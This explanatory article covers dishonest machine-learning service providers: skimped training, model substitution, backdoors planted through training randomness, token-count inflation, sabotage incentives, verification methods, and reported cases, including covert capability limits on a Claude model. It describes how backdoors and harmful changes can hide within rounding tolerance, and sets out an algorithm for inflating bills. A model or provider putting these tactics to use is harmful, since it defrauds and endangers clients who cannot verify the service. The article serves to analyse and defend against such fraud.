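# Untrusted machine-learning-as-a-service providers: degraded, sabotaged and colluding models, and how clients can check them

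## Outsourced machine learning and the dishonest provider

Machine learning as a service (MLaaS) is the practice of paying an outside company to train, adapt or run a machine-learning model. Organisations buy it because few of them have the specialised chips, large datasets and engineers that modern models need. Cloud platforms such as Amazon SageMaker, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure ML sell the whole process, from training to deployment, and firms such as Replicate and Together AI sell access to models that run on their own machines. The client has to trust the provider to do the job correctly. As Badash, Boneh and colleagues point out in *Hawkeye* (2026), that includes trusting it not to insert hidden behaviour or take shortcuts, such as training for fewer steps than agreed.

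Most security research on these services focuses on users who steal models or outsiders who trick them, rather than on dishonest providers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classified 120 studies of language models sold as services. Of these, 44.2% examined whether a model keeps to its rules under attack, and only 13.3% examined accountability, availability and cost, or whether customers get the model they pay for. The real imbalance is probably larger, because the survey took only a representative sample of the work on rule-breaking but tried to cover the neglected topics in full.

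### Models, weights and training

A running example comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A bank wants a loan classifier, a program that takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The bank outsources the training to a fictional provider called Snoogle.

The classifier is a formula with a fixed structure, its architecture, and many numbers, its weights, that training adjusts. In each training step, Snoogle's machines run a small batch of past applications through the model, measure how far the outputs are from the right answers, and move each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A full pass through the data is called an epoch, and training may take several. Ideally, training would find the weights with the smallest total error on the training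 data, but nobody can compute that optimum for large networks. The final weights depend on the data, the settings, the number of steps and the random numbers that start the process, so the bank has no single correct result to check the trained model against.

The client can keep some labelled applications from Snoogle as a held-out test set and measure how often the finished model gets them right.

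### Three ways of buying

The bank may outsource the training and run the finished model on its own machines. It sends the provider past applications and perhaps an architecture, and gets back the weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a client that runs the delivered model on the held-out test set and accepts it if the accuracy reaches a target. The target can come from the contract, the bank's knowledge of its business, or a simpler model that it trained in-house. This client can read every weight and run as many tests as it likes without the provider watching, but it cannot observe the training.

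Fine-tuning through an interface gives the client much less. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller dataset of the client's own. Suppose the bank wants a language model that reads the letters applicants attach to their forms. In Google Cloud's *Tuning API*, a client submits the name of a base model and the location of a training file, and receives the name of the tuned model and an endpoint, an address for sending queries. If the model is proprietary, the client never sees the weights. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that the client therefore depends on the provider for both the tuning and every later answer. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the platform can show validation scores during training if the client supplies a validation file. However, the provider produces those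 scores itself, and a file the bank has uploaded is no longer held out.

OpenAI, one of the large sellers, is leaving this market. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to its self-serve fine-tuning have been unable to start jobs since May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to from 6 January 2027. Tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires their base model, so a bank with such a model will still be able to query it but not have OpenAI retrain it.

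In the third arrangement, the bank trains nothing. It picks a model from a price list, sends prompts and gets text back. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token (a word or piece of a word). *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned these for the top 20 candidate tokens, Together AI for a single token, and Anthropic and Mistral not at all. The provider keeps the weights, machines and software. If the client buys through a reseller, it may have no contract with that provider. The reseller may claim that its model comes from a well-known developer, and the client has no ready way to confirm it.

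The obvious fraud is substitution, in which the provider serves a different, usually cheaper, model than the one it offered. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that use the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, which a client cannot detect from any single response.

Access to a model is white-box if someone can read its weights, and black-box if they can only submit inputs and see outputs. Many papers on attacks use these terms for the attacker's access, but Goldwasser and colleagues use them for the client's, which is the sense that matters when the provider may be dishonest. A client has white-box access to a model the provider delivers, but only black-box access to one the provider hosts.

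### Providers that save, harm or collude

A rational provider cheats only when cheating is profitable, which typically means doing less work for the same fee. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a client pays for three epochs over 100,000 samples and gets one epoch over 50,000, a sixth of the agreed computation. The resulting model may pass rough checks but do worse on unusual cases. The provider could also start from a weaker base model than the contract names. Either way, the client gets a degraded model, one that the provider has knowingly made or left worse than promised. This provider does not want the bank's lending to go wrong, and would much prefer that the bank never noticed the cheating.

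A malicious provider is willing to harm the client even at a loss to itself. It delivers a sabotaged model whose failures are chosen to do damage or to serve someone else. The failures may be hidden in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a secret signal called the trigger. The whole company need not be involved. Jin and colleagues imagine a single employee who secretly adds backdoor examples to the training set and deletes them after training. Gu and colleagues fully described the malicious trainer in 2017, yet *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) still presented a machine-learning-as-a-service server as a novel adversary for research on detecting backdoors.

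A colluding provider coordinates secretly with someone who gains from the client's loss. In *Trust-Based Cloud Machine Learning Model Selection*, Qolomany, Mohammed and colleagues (2020) consider this threat in factories and cities, where cloud companies build models from sensor data and send them back to small devices that predict, for example, traffic or the remaining life of an engine. In two sentences, they assume a provider that aims to deliver a model with "sub-optimal or erroneous results" and that profits by colluding with the client's business competitors. In their experiments, they simulate the damage by tampering with training data, and test a trust score based on how far models agree with one another.

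Snoogle could collude with loan applicants against the bank by selling them a "profile-cleaning" service that tells each of them which last digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan. Such a scheme blurs the difference between greed and malice. When a rational provider can gain only saved computing time, a fine larger than the savings should keep it honest, but that reasoning fails if a rival or a crowd of bad borrowers is also paying it to cheat.

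### Three questions about a model

Clients tend to ask together whether the provider did the promised work, whether the model is as good as it should be, and whether it contains anything hidden, but a good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

Snoogle might train exactly as agreed on poor data and honestly deliver a bad model. It might skip half the epochs and still reach the target accuracy, in which case the bank gets a decent model but is billed for work Snoogle didn't do. An accurate model might also contain a backdoor even though Snoogle ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model a provider can plant a backdoor just by tampering with the random numbers used in training. A check of the work therefore has to cover the randomness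 too. The client can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest.

Work on cryptographic checking divides along similar lines. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) separates verifiable training, verifiable testing and verifiable inference (running a finished model to get an output). Proofs of training and inference check whether the provider did the work as claimed, while proofs of testing concern the model's quality and guard against inflated accuracy reports. None of the three involves searching the model for hidden behaviour.

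Checking the provider's work also requires a promise precise enough to check against. The bank can set one by specifying the data, the architecture and the procedure. If it hires Snoogle for its expertise and leaves those choices to it, there may be no agreed procedure to verify, and Goldwasser and colleagues regard that case as considerably harder. For a hosted model, the promise is easier to write down. Zhou and colleagues define it as D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε for every input x in the client's workload. Here S is whatever actually answers the requests, M is the model in the contract, D is a distance between the probabilities the two give to possible answers, and ε is a small tolerance. Because the bound must hold for every input, a provider that behaves well only on average, or only when it suspects a test, does not meet it. A second condition requires the charge to follow the published price.

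### What the client has to work with

Zhou and colleagues also assessed 50 defences and found that clients cannot use any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation. If the provider won't cooperate, a client's options depend on what it already has.

| The client holds | Did the provider do the promised work? | Is the model as good as it should be? | Does it hide anything? |
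|---|---|---|---|
| A held-out test set | A hint at most, since an under-trained model can pass | Yes, on average, for inputs like those in the set | Very unlikely to show |
| The weights | Not from the weights alone, which are the product of training and no record of it | Yes, when combined with test data | Sometimes, since inspection finds some backdoors and misses others |
| A reference model | For a hosted model, yes, within statistical limits | Only relative to the reference | Only where the two models differ on inputs the client tries |
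| Outputs only | Weak evidence | Only if the client can judge the answers itself | Hardly ever |

Test data is unlikely to expose hidden behaviour with a rare trigger. If one application in a million contains the trigger, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one.

A reference model is a trusted copy of the promised model. If the model's weights are public, the client can run a reference itself or rent one from a provider it trusts, then send the same prompts to the reference and to the model being checked. A proprietary model usually has no such copy outside the company that made it. Even with a good reference, comparison is difficult because of how computers do arithmetic.

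### Quantization, rounding and commitments

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A common 16-bit format, BF16, has 7 bits for the fractional part of each number, and an 8-bit format, FP8, has only 3. A model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 at 8 bits, so the smaller version needs fewer chips. It keeps much of the original's ability, but its outputs shift slightly. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed quantized copy as substitution, which tempts providers because the shift is small. Some marketplaces label quantized models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, has a list of possible labels, *PublicEndpointQuantization*, that runs from 4-bit to 32-bit formats and includes "unknown".

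An honest provider's outputs can vary too. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Badash and colleagues give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which FP16 can't represent, so it rounds to −65,504 and adding 65,504 gives 0. Chips differ in the order and precision with which they add up long lists of products. The same four-term multiplication gave 0 on NVIDIA's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100.

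In a language model, such a difference can decide between two nearly tied tokens, after which the texts diverge. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, cite measurements by Yuan and co-workers on a mathematics test, in which the same model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its answer length by up to 9,000 tokens across 12 hardware and software configurations. The number of requests that a machine processes together also affects the output, and a hosted service mixes requests from many clients. One Llama model's standard prompt includes the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make runs spanning two days differ.

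A client that compares outputs must therefore allow some tolerance, and Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could hide harmful changes within it. More reproducible arithmetic can reduce the tolerance needed. Cooper and colleagues fix the order of additions so that a model's main layers produce bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips, but the provider has to run their software. Badash and colleagues reproduce the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, but this requires knowing which chip the provider used.

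The remaining tool is the commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Snoogle can publish the fingerprint of its base model without revealing the weights, and if it later swaps the model, the fingerprints won't match. Jin and colleagues require publication before any contract exists, so that the provider cannot design a base model to target a particular client. This doesn't protect clients from a base model that was bad for everyone from the start, because a commitment shows only whether the weights have changed.

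Fingerprints are also sensitive to rounding. An auditor who repeats a training step on a different chip may get numbers that differ in the last digit, and even that small difference produces a completely different fingerprint. Jin and colleagues' scheme therefore uses fingerprints only to confirm that the provider's stored numbers are the ones it committed to. The auditor then compares the recomputed numbers directly with the stored ones and accepts small differences.

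## Why a provider might deliver a worse model

How much checking a client needs depends on what the provider could gain by cheating. Usually the provider would save computation, but any provider that charges by the token can also inflate the bill, and some providers compete with their own customers.

### Doing less work for the same fee

The provider of a hosted model can save money by running a smaller one. The arithmetic needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of weights used, so a model that uses a tenth as many weights costs around a tenth as much to run. The provider can also save on chips by quantizing the model. When the client buys training, the provider can stop early or use less data. A provider that also prepares the data has more ways to save, as *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) points out. The provider can label only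 some of the examples, buy cheap and careless labels, or skip the tedious work of removing bad records.

A newer way for providers to save money is to lower the model's reasoning effort. Many language models write out long working before they answer, and the provider may hide this working from the client. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements, and cites others, showing that the energy needed for an output grows in proportion to its length. Cutting the working from 4,000 tokens to 1,000 would therefore save about three quarters of the energy spent on it. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee keeps the whole saving. One that charges per token and counts honestly also loses revenue, so it has little reason to shorten the working unless it continues to bill for the missing tokens.

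A rational provider weighs the saving against the risk. Let S be what it saves by cheating, p the chance that the client catches it, and L everything it then loses, including refunds, damages and future business. Cheating pays when

S > p × L.

L must therefore exceed S/p to deter the provider. If cheating saves $40,000 and the client has a 5% chance of noticing, the provider must stand to lose more than $800,000. A check that raises the chance to 10% halves that figure. If a rival of the client is paying the provider to cheat, the payment is added to S.

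The provider also chooses how much to cheat, and a small fraud can be harder to deter than a large one. Suppose it swaps the model on only a tenth of requests, and its saving falls to $4,000 while the chance of detection falls twentyfold, to 0.25%. The loss needed to deter it then rises to $1.6 million.

### Quality that the client cannot judge

For many clients p is close to zero, because they can't tell a good model from a mediocre one. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in car repair and medicine. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives the examples of clothes, which a buyer can judge before paying, and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it. Other goods remain hard to judge even after use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these credence goods, with repair services as a typical example.

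Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) argue in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the difficulty arises because the seller understands the buyer's needs better than the buyer does. A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair can't tell whether a cheap adjustment would have fixed it. The seller can exploit this in several ways. Snoogle undertreats the bank if it trains a small model when the bank needs a large one, and overtreats it if it sells a large model when a small one would work as well. It overcharges the bank if it trains a small model, which is all the bank needs, but bills for a large one.

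How a dishonest seller cheats depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a garage whose customer can't see the repair but pays only if the car works. The garage does the cheap repair whenever that is enough and bills for the expensive one. If the customer can inspect the replaced parts, the garage can't bill for work it didn't do, but it can still do unnecessary work. Similarly, if the bank pays for any model that reaches a target accuracy and checks nothing else, Snoogle's best plan is to do the least work that passes. If the bank demands proof of every training step, Snoogle has to do the work it bills for, but it can still talk the bank into a longer training run than necessary.

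The garage analogy fits best when the bank hires Snoogle to choose the model using its expertise. A client that orders a named model from a price list has already decided what it needs, and only needs to know whether it received that model.

Most clients of hosted models should also be less reassured than the theory suggests. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market can push sellers to set prices that keep them honest when customers are alike, have little reason to take one seller's diagnosis to another, and can either verify what the seller did or hold it liable for supplying a cheap treatment that was not good enough. Every earlier study they reviewed assumed verification or liability, but the client of a hosted model often has neither. Even the bank, which can see whether its borrowers repay, has to wait months or years to find out, and never learns whether the applicants it refused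 would have repaid.

### Tokens that the client cannot count

A provider can overcharge without changing the model. Artola Velasco and colleagues analyse providers that return the right text but misreport how many tokens it took. A model's vocabulary usually offers several ways to split the same string into tokens. In their example, a model asked for the world's oldest city produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can claim that the model produced "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge for four. The client cannot detect this because it cannot see which tokens the model generated.

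One defence would be to make providers publish the probability that the model gave each token. Services commonly restrict the model to likely tokens. Under top-p sampling, the model picks from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. A reported token from outside that set can't have come from the model, and the client could contest the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split of a text into tokens that passes this test is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

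A cheating provider doesn't need the longest version. The same researchers wrote a simple algorithm that takes the token with the highest number in the vocabulary, usually a long one, splits it in two, and repeats this a set number of times. If every token in the result is still plausible, the algorithm reports the inflated count. Otherwise it reports the true one.

In a test with a small Llama model and 600 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, this method increased the bill by up to 11.2% when the sampling setting was 0.99. The maximum increase fell to 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the plausibility check over a wide range of profit margins. However, the method worked only at temperatures above 1, which make unlikely tokens more common and suit creative writing better than reading loan letters. A provider that publishes no probabilities doesn't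 face these limits, although a client with many outputs might detect odd splits statistically.

Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a newcomer advertises the same model at $8 but reports 1.25 times as many tokens. The newcomer earns as much per answer while attracting customers with its lower advertised price.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, because the client can count characters itself. They proved that, if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its parts, only prices based solely on characters remove the incentive to misreport tokens. A provider can switch by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. In their simulation with the Llama model, a provider that switched still made money on 92% to 94% of outputs. It lost money on those with few characters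 per token, which were often in languages other than English. Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier. It also wouldn't help with hidden working, because the client can't count characters it never sees.

### Cheap versions made worse on purpose

Sellers sometimes make a product worse even though doing so saves them nothing. In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its standard one. According to *Damaged goods* (University of Groningen, 2017), a computer magazine found that the two printers were identical except for extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996) explains such cases as a way to charge different buyers different prices, and notes that everyone may end up better off.

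Suppose, for example, that a business values a full model at $100 and a crippled version at $40, while a hobbyist values them at $30 and $25, and neither version costs anything to supply. If the provider sells only the full model, it earns the most by charging $100, which the hobbyist won't pay. If it also offers the crippled version at $25, it has to cut the full price to $85, because otherwise the business would get a better deal on the crippled one. The provider then earns $110 instead of $100. The business saves $15, and the hobbyist gets a model at a price it is willing to pay.

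Selling a damaged version alongside the full one raises profit only if the damage matters most to the buyers who would pay most. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the exact condition. Let v be a buyer's value for the full product, λ(v) the same buyer's value for the damaged one, and c the cost of supplying either. Selling both raises profit if (λ(v) − c)/(v − c) falls as v rises, around the price that the seller would charge for the full product alone. If the crippled model in the example were worth 60% of the full one to both buyers, the provider would earn only $76 by selling both, less than by selling only the full model. McAfee also assumes that the seller has market power, since rivals in a competitive market would offer the full product at the lower price.

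This theory explains why a provider might sell a deliberately limited, cheap version of its model, but it does little to explain secret degradation, because buyers can sort themselves between two versions only if they know that one is worse. McAfee once sent pairs of parcels by FedEx's next-day and second-day services to test whether the company held back the slower ones. Three of the four second-day parcels sat in Los Angeles for a day, but he had paid only for second-day delivery on those. Holding back the next-day parcels as well would have been fraud, and a provider does the equivalent if it charges for the full model and serves the limited one.

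### Suppliers that compete with their customers

AI developers sell access to their models to companies that make programming tools, but they also sell programming tools themselves, so they might gain if those companies' products got worse. Beard, Kaserman and Mayo (2001), in *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage*, studied a dominant firm that supplies an essential input to an industry and can also enter that industry. They define sabotage as anything the firm does, other than raising its price, to increase its rivals' costs. They found that the firm has an incentive to sabotage rivals only when regulation holds down the price of the input. A likely reason is that an unregulated supplier can profit from its rivals' success by charging them more, and sabotage would reduce its sales to them. Regulators don't generally cap the price of access to AI models, so taken alone this result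 gives little reason to expect AI developers to sabotage their customers.

Other assumptions lead to different answers. *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries* (Mandy and Sappington, 2007) found that raising a rival's costs is typically profitable whether the firms compete on price or on quantity. Reducing demand for the rival's product is often profitable when firms compete on quantity, but not when they compete on price. A degraded model could have both effects on a rival's programming tool. The tool might need more attempts to finish a task, which would raise the rival's costs, and might write worse code, which would reduce demand.

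*Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up* (Allain, Chambolle and Rey, 2015) is closer to the case of a hosted model, because it considers an input whose quality nobody can verify. In its model, two customers must invest before obtaining support from one of two suppliers. When all four firms are independent, competition leads the suppliers to offer full quality at cost. If one supplier merges with one customer, the merged firm benefits from giving the other customer poor support. That customer expects this and relies on the remaining supplier, which can now charge more, so the customer has less reason to invest. Distrust alone can therefore hurt a rival, even if it never receives a degraded input. There is also evidence of actual sabotage, at least in telephone networks. Sappington cites two empirical studies of sabotage by companies that sold network access to their retail competitors.

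In two recent disputes over programming tools, AI developers openly refused to supply their models. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy the maker of Cursor for $60 billion, and Shah and Kalia (2026) reported that it completed the purchase in August. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would wind down its supply to Cursor. It proposed a cut-off of 12 November and said it would not provide future models in the meantime. The company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, and cited earlier breaches by Musk's companies. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by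 the market-research firm IDC, described the decision as a competitive move that strengthened Codex.

Anthropic had restricted another programming tool, Windsurf, in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying it. Windsurf said Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to two Claude models. Nobody had confirmed the purchase, according to van Klinken's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported that he also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

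Neither case is evidence of covert degradation. A customer that loses its supply knows it and can look elsewhere, and the supplier loses the sales but doesn't risk being accused of fraud. Secretly serving a worse model makes more sense for a supplier that can't refuse to sell, perhaps because of a contract or a competition authority, or for one that wants to keep the revenue while its rival's product declines. This fits Beard and colleagues' finding that sabotage becomes attractive once regulation prevents the supplier from raising its price.

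### Paying for test results

For outsourced training, Saig and colleagues propose a contract that makes skimping unprofitable. The client first announces how much it will pay for each possible score on a held-out test set. The provider then decides how many training examples to buy and trains a classifier. If the classifier gets j of the m test examples right, the client pays the announced amount t(j). The provider chooses the number of training examples, n, to maximise its average payment minus their cost, c(n).

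The client can't simply punish every poor result, because a classifier that scores 74% may have been trained on too little data or on plenty of data with an unlucky draw of examples. A flat fee leads the provider to choose the cheapest option. A fee that rises linearly with accuracy works better, but Saig and colleagues show that it isn't the best use of a fixed budget. The best contract often pays the whole budget if the score reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise.

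They derive the necessary budget for a provider that chooses between a small training set costing c₁ and a large one costing c₂. It is

B = (c₂ − c₁) / TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well test scores separate the two choices. It runs from 0, if both produce the same spread of scores, to 1, if no score could come from both. When the contract is a simple threshold, TV is how much more likely the provider is to pass if it uses the large training set.

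The formula is the deterrence inequality with the fee as the loss and c₂ − c₁ as the saving. It also corrects the simple version, which ignored the chance that an honest provider fails the test. The deterrent is how much cheating raises the provider's chance of losing the fee, so a provider that is likely to lose it either way has little reason to be honest.

Suppose the bank's classifier would be 94% accurate if Snoogle trained it on 100,000 past applications and 93.6% accurate if Snoogle used only 50,000, and that training on all 100,000 costs Snoogle $40,000 more. With a test set of 1,000 applications, chance variation in the test cases nearly hides the difference in accuracy. TV is about 0.21, and the bank has to offer a fee of about $190,000. With 10,000 test applications, TV rises to about 0.59 and the fee falls to about $67,000. Even then, an honest Snoogle would miss the best threshold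 about one time in five and go unpaid for its work. A real provider would presumably want compensation for that risk.

When the provider has two choices of effort, the best contract pays for exactly those scores that are more likely after the larger effort. Saig and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which describes the best way to decide between two statistical hypotheses. With more than two choices, a threshold contract is still optimal if a higher score is always stronger evidence of a larger training set and if extra spending brings diminishing returns. In experiments on published accuracy records for many datasets and training methods, threshold contracts were optimal in more than 85% of cases. Restricting the client to simple contracts generally raised the budget by less than 1%.

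They looked most closely at neural networks and decision trees trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Larger test sets lowered the necessary budget, though it stayed above the provider's actual costs. The budget could also differ greatly between the two types of classifier when they needed the same amount of data. Both reached about 94% accuracy with 23,170 examples, but decision trees cost far more to delegate because their scores were weaker evidence of the provider's effort.

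All this assumes that the client knows how accuracy improves with more data. In a second set of experiments, the client had only a small pilot dataset. It trained a few models on that data, fitted a curve of the form a − b·n^(−c), where n is the number of training examples and a, b and c are constants, and extrapolated to larger datasets. With the best fitting method, the resulting contracts led the provider to use roughly 10 to 30 times as much data as the pilot set contained. Underestimating the achievable accuracy lost the client a little accuracy, but if the client overestimated it even slightly, the provider used the smallest dataset available, because more effort was unlikely to earn the fee.

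The method works only if the provider never sees the test set and both sides know the costs of training. The provider must also be rational and have no reason to cheat except to save effort. A malicious provider can deliver an accurate classifier with a backdoor and collect the full fee. For hosted language models, Artola Velasco and colleagues point to a related scheme by Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, which ties payment to the quality of the text so the provider has no reason to run a cheaper model.

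### Reputation, competition and liability

Even without a special contract, a provider that gets caught may lose future business. How much this deters it depends partly on whether clients talk to one another. Suppose a provider saves $40,000 on each of 20 clients, and each client independently has a 5% chance of catching it. If clients keep their discoveries to themselves, the provider is deterred only if it would lose more than $800,000 from each client that catches it. If one client's discovery would make all 20 leave, the provider has about a 64% chance of losing them all, and a total loss of $1.25 million, or about $62,000 per client, is enough to deter it.

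Repeat business also discourages cheating. A 5% chance of detection each month becomes a 46% chance over a year, although the provider's savings add up too, and a provider about to close a service has no future sales to protect. Artola Velasco and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough. They note that companies in other industries have deceived buyers for profit despite having a reputation to lose, such as carmakers that falsified emissions data, and that a growing number of small AI providers have less to lose.

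Clients can switch providers in a competitive market, but this only helps if they can tell which provider is better. If they compare only prices, a provider that secretly runs a smaller model can undercut an honest one, and so can a provider that inflates its token counts. Thin profit margins also make each customer less valuable, so the threat of losing one deters providers less.

Liability could raise L directly, but the client has to prove its case. A provider can plausibly blame small changes in a hosted model's outputs on differences between chips and software, so a client may be suspicious enough to leave without having enough evidence to sue. The contract may also limit damages. If the bank paid $500,000 and the contract caps damages at that amount, a 5% chance of a successful claim costs the provider $25,000 on average, less than the $40,000 it saves. Liability alone would deter the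 provider only if the bank's chance of proving the fraud exceeded 8%.

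## What providers have been found to do

Users often suspect providers of quietly weakening their models, but few cases are well documented. Most of those involve Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, perhaps partly because it has published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Anthropic once weakened a model on purpose and said so, and it has attributed two other periods of poor quality mainly to its own mistakes. Further accusations, from November 2026, remain unproven.

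### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first well-known attempt to measure whether a hosted model was getting worse. The researchers put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In the first edition of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users who had complained that the model was getting worse took this as proof.

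Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that a change in behaviour does not show a loss of ability. Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they added composite numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version could tell the two apart, and the June version had only switched its default guess. The programming result also reflected a change in behaviour. The June version wrapped its code in marks that tell a chat window how to display it, and the test ran the whole output, marks included, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

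A later edition of the study used a balanced set of numbers, on which accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. That is still a large drop, but a change in guessing habits can produce large drops on any narrow test. Changed behaviour can still harm a client even when the model is as capable as before. If the bank's software passes a model's output straight to another program, a few new formatting marks will break the software.

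### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's tests and restrictions. In one passage, Anthropic said it would make the model less useful for "frontier LLM development" without telling the user. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (which feed data into the first and longest stage of a large model's training), systems for training across many machines, and machine-learning chip design. Anthropic rewrote the passage two days later, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had already quoted the original on his blog.

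The original text named three kinds of method. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's intermediate calculations to push its answers in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so a provider can switch the altered version on for selected requests. With any of these methods, the client still gets an answer from a model very close to the one it ordered.

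Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all organisations used the service equally, the affected ones would have received weakened answers to at least 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because companies that build large models tend to send more requests than most.

Anthropic gave safety as its reason. In the revised *System Card* (2026), it writes that it worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it remains unsure how severe that risk is. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that technical enforcement was needed because the developers most willing to break the terms would otherwise gain the most.

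The revised card also reports that the original limits changed the model's capabilities while it was answering. Early prototypes of the limits caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Anthropic discusses these failures as a possible welfare problem for the model, but they also suggest that it takes some engineering to weaken a model without obvious symptoms.

Press accounts disagreed about what the limits targeted. According to the original card, only the restrictions on frontier model development were hidden, while those on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) were visible. Tokenfeed's *Anthropic's invisible hand gets caught in the cookie jar* contradicts the card by naming distillation as the target.

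Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5's documentation did not disclose the restriction and that the model quietly rerouted requests to a lesser one. The model's 319-page card contradicts both claims, since it announced the policy and ruled out falling back to a different model. But a client who had read the whole card still couldn't tell which answers Anthropic had weakened, because the card announced only the policy.

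### The critics and the reversal

Much of the anger was about this uncertainty. A researcher who follows Fable 5's advice and has a training run fail needs to know whether the idea or the advice was bad. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from people who rarely agree. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease can also involve AI development.

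Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, disputed the safety argument. He argued that if the aim is to slow the frontier down, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had done the reverse, so the frontier would keep advancing and its lead would grow. His argument doesn't address Anthropic's worry about developers with weaker safeguards, but it shows that the policy served the company's commercial interests as well as its stated aim.

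Other critics judged the restriction separately from its concealment. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, including competitive ones, to keep others from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, but he thought doing so covertly was a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the end of the concealment but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

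Anthropic backed down within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the company must make it robust before release, which takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Hiding a safeguard also removes one of the main ways a provider learns that it has affected the wrong users, because users complain about false positives that they can see.

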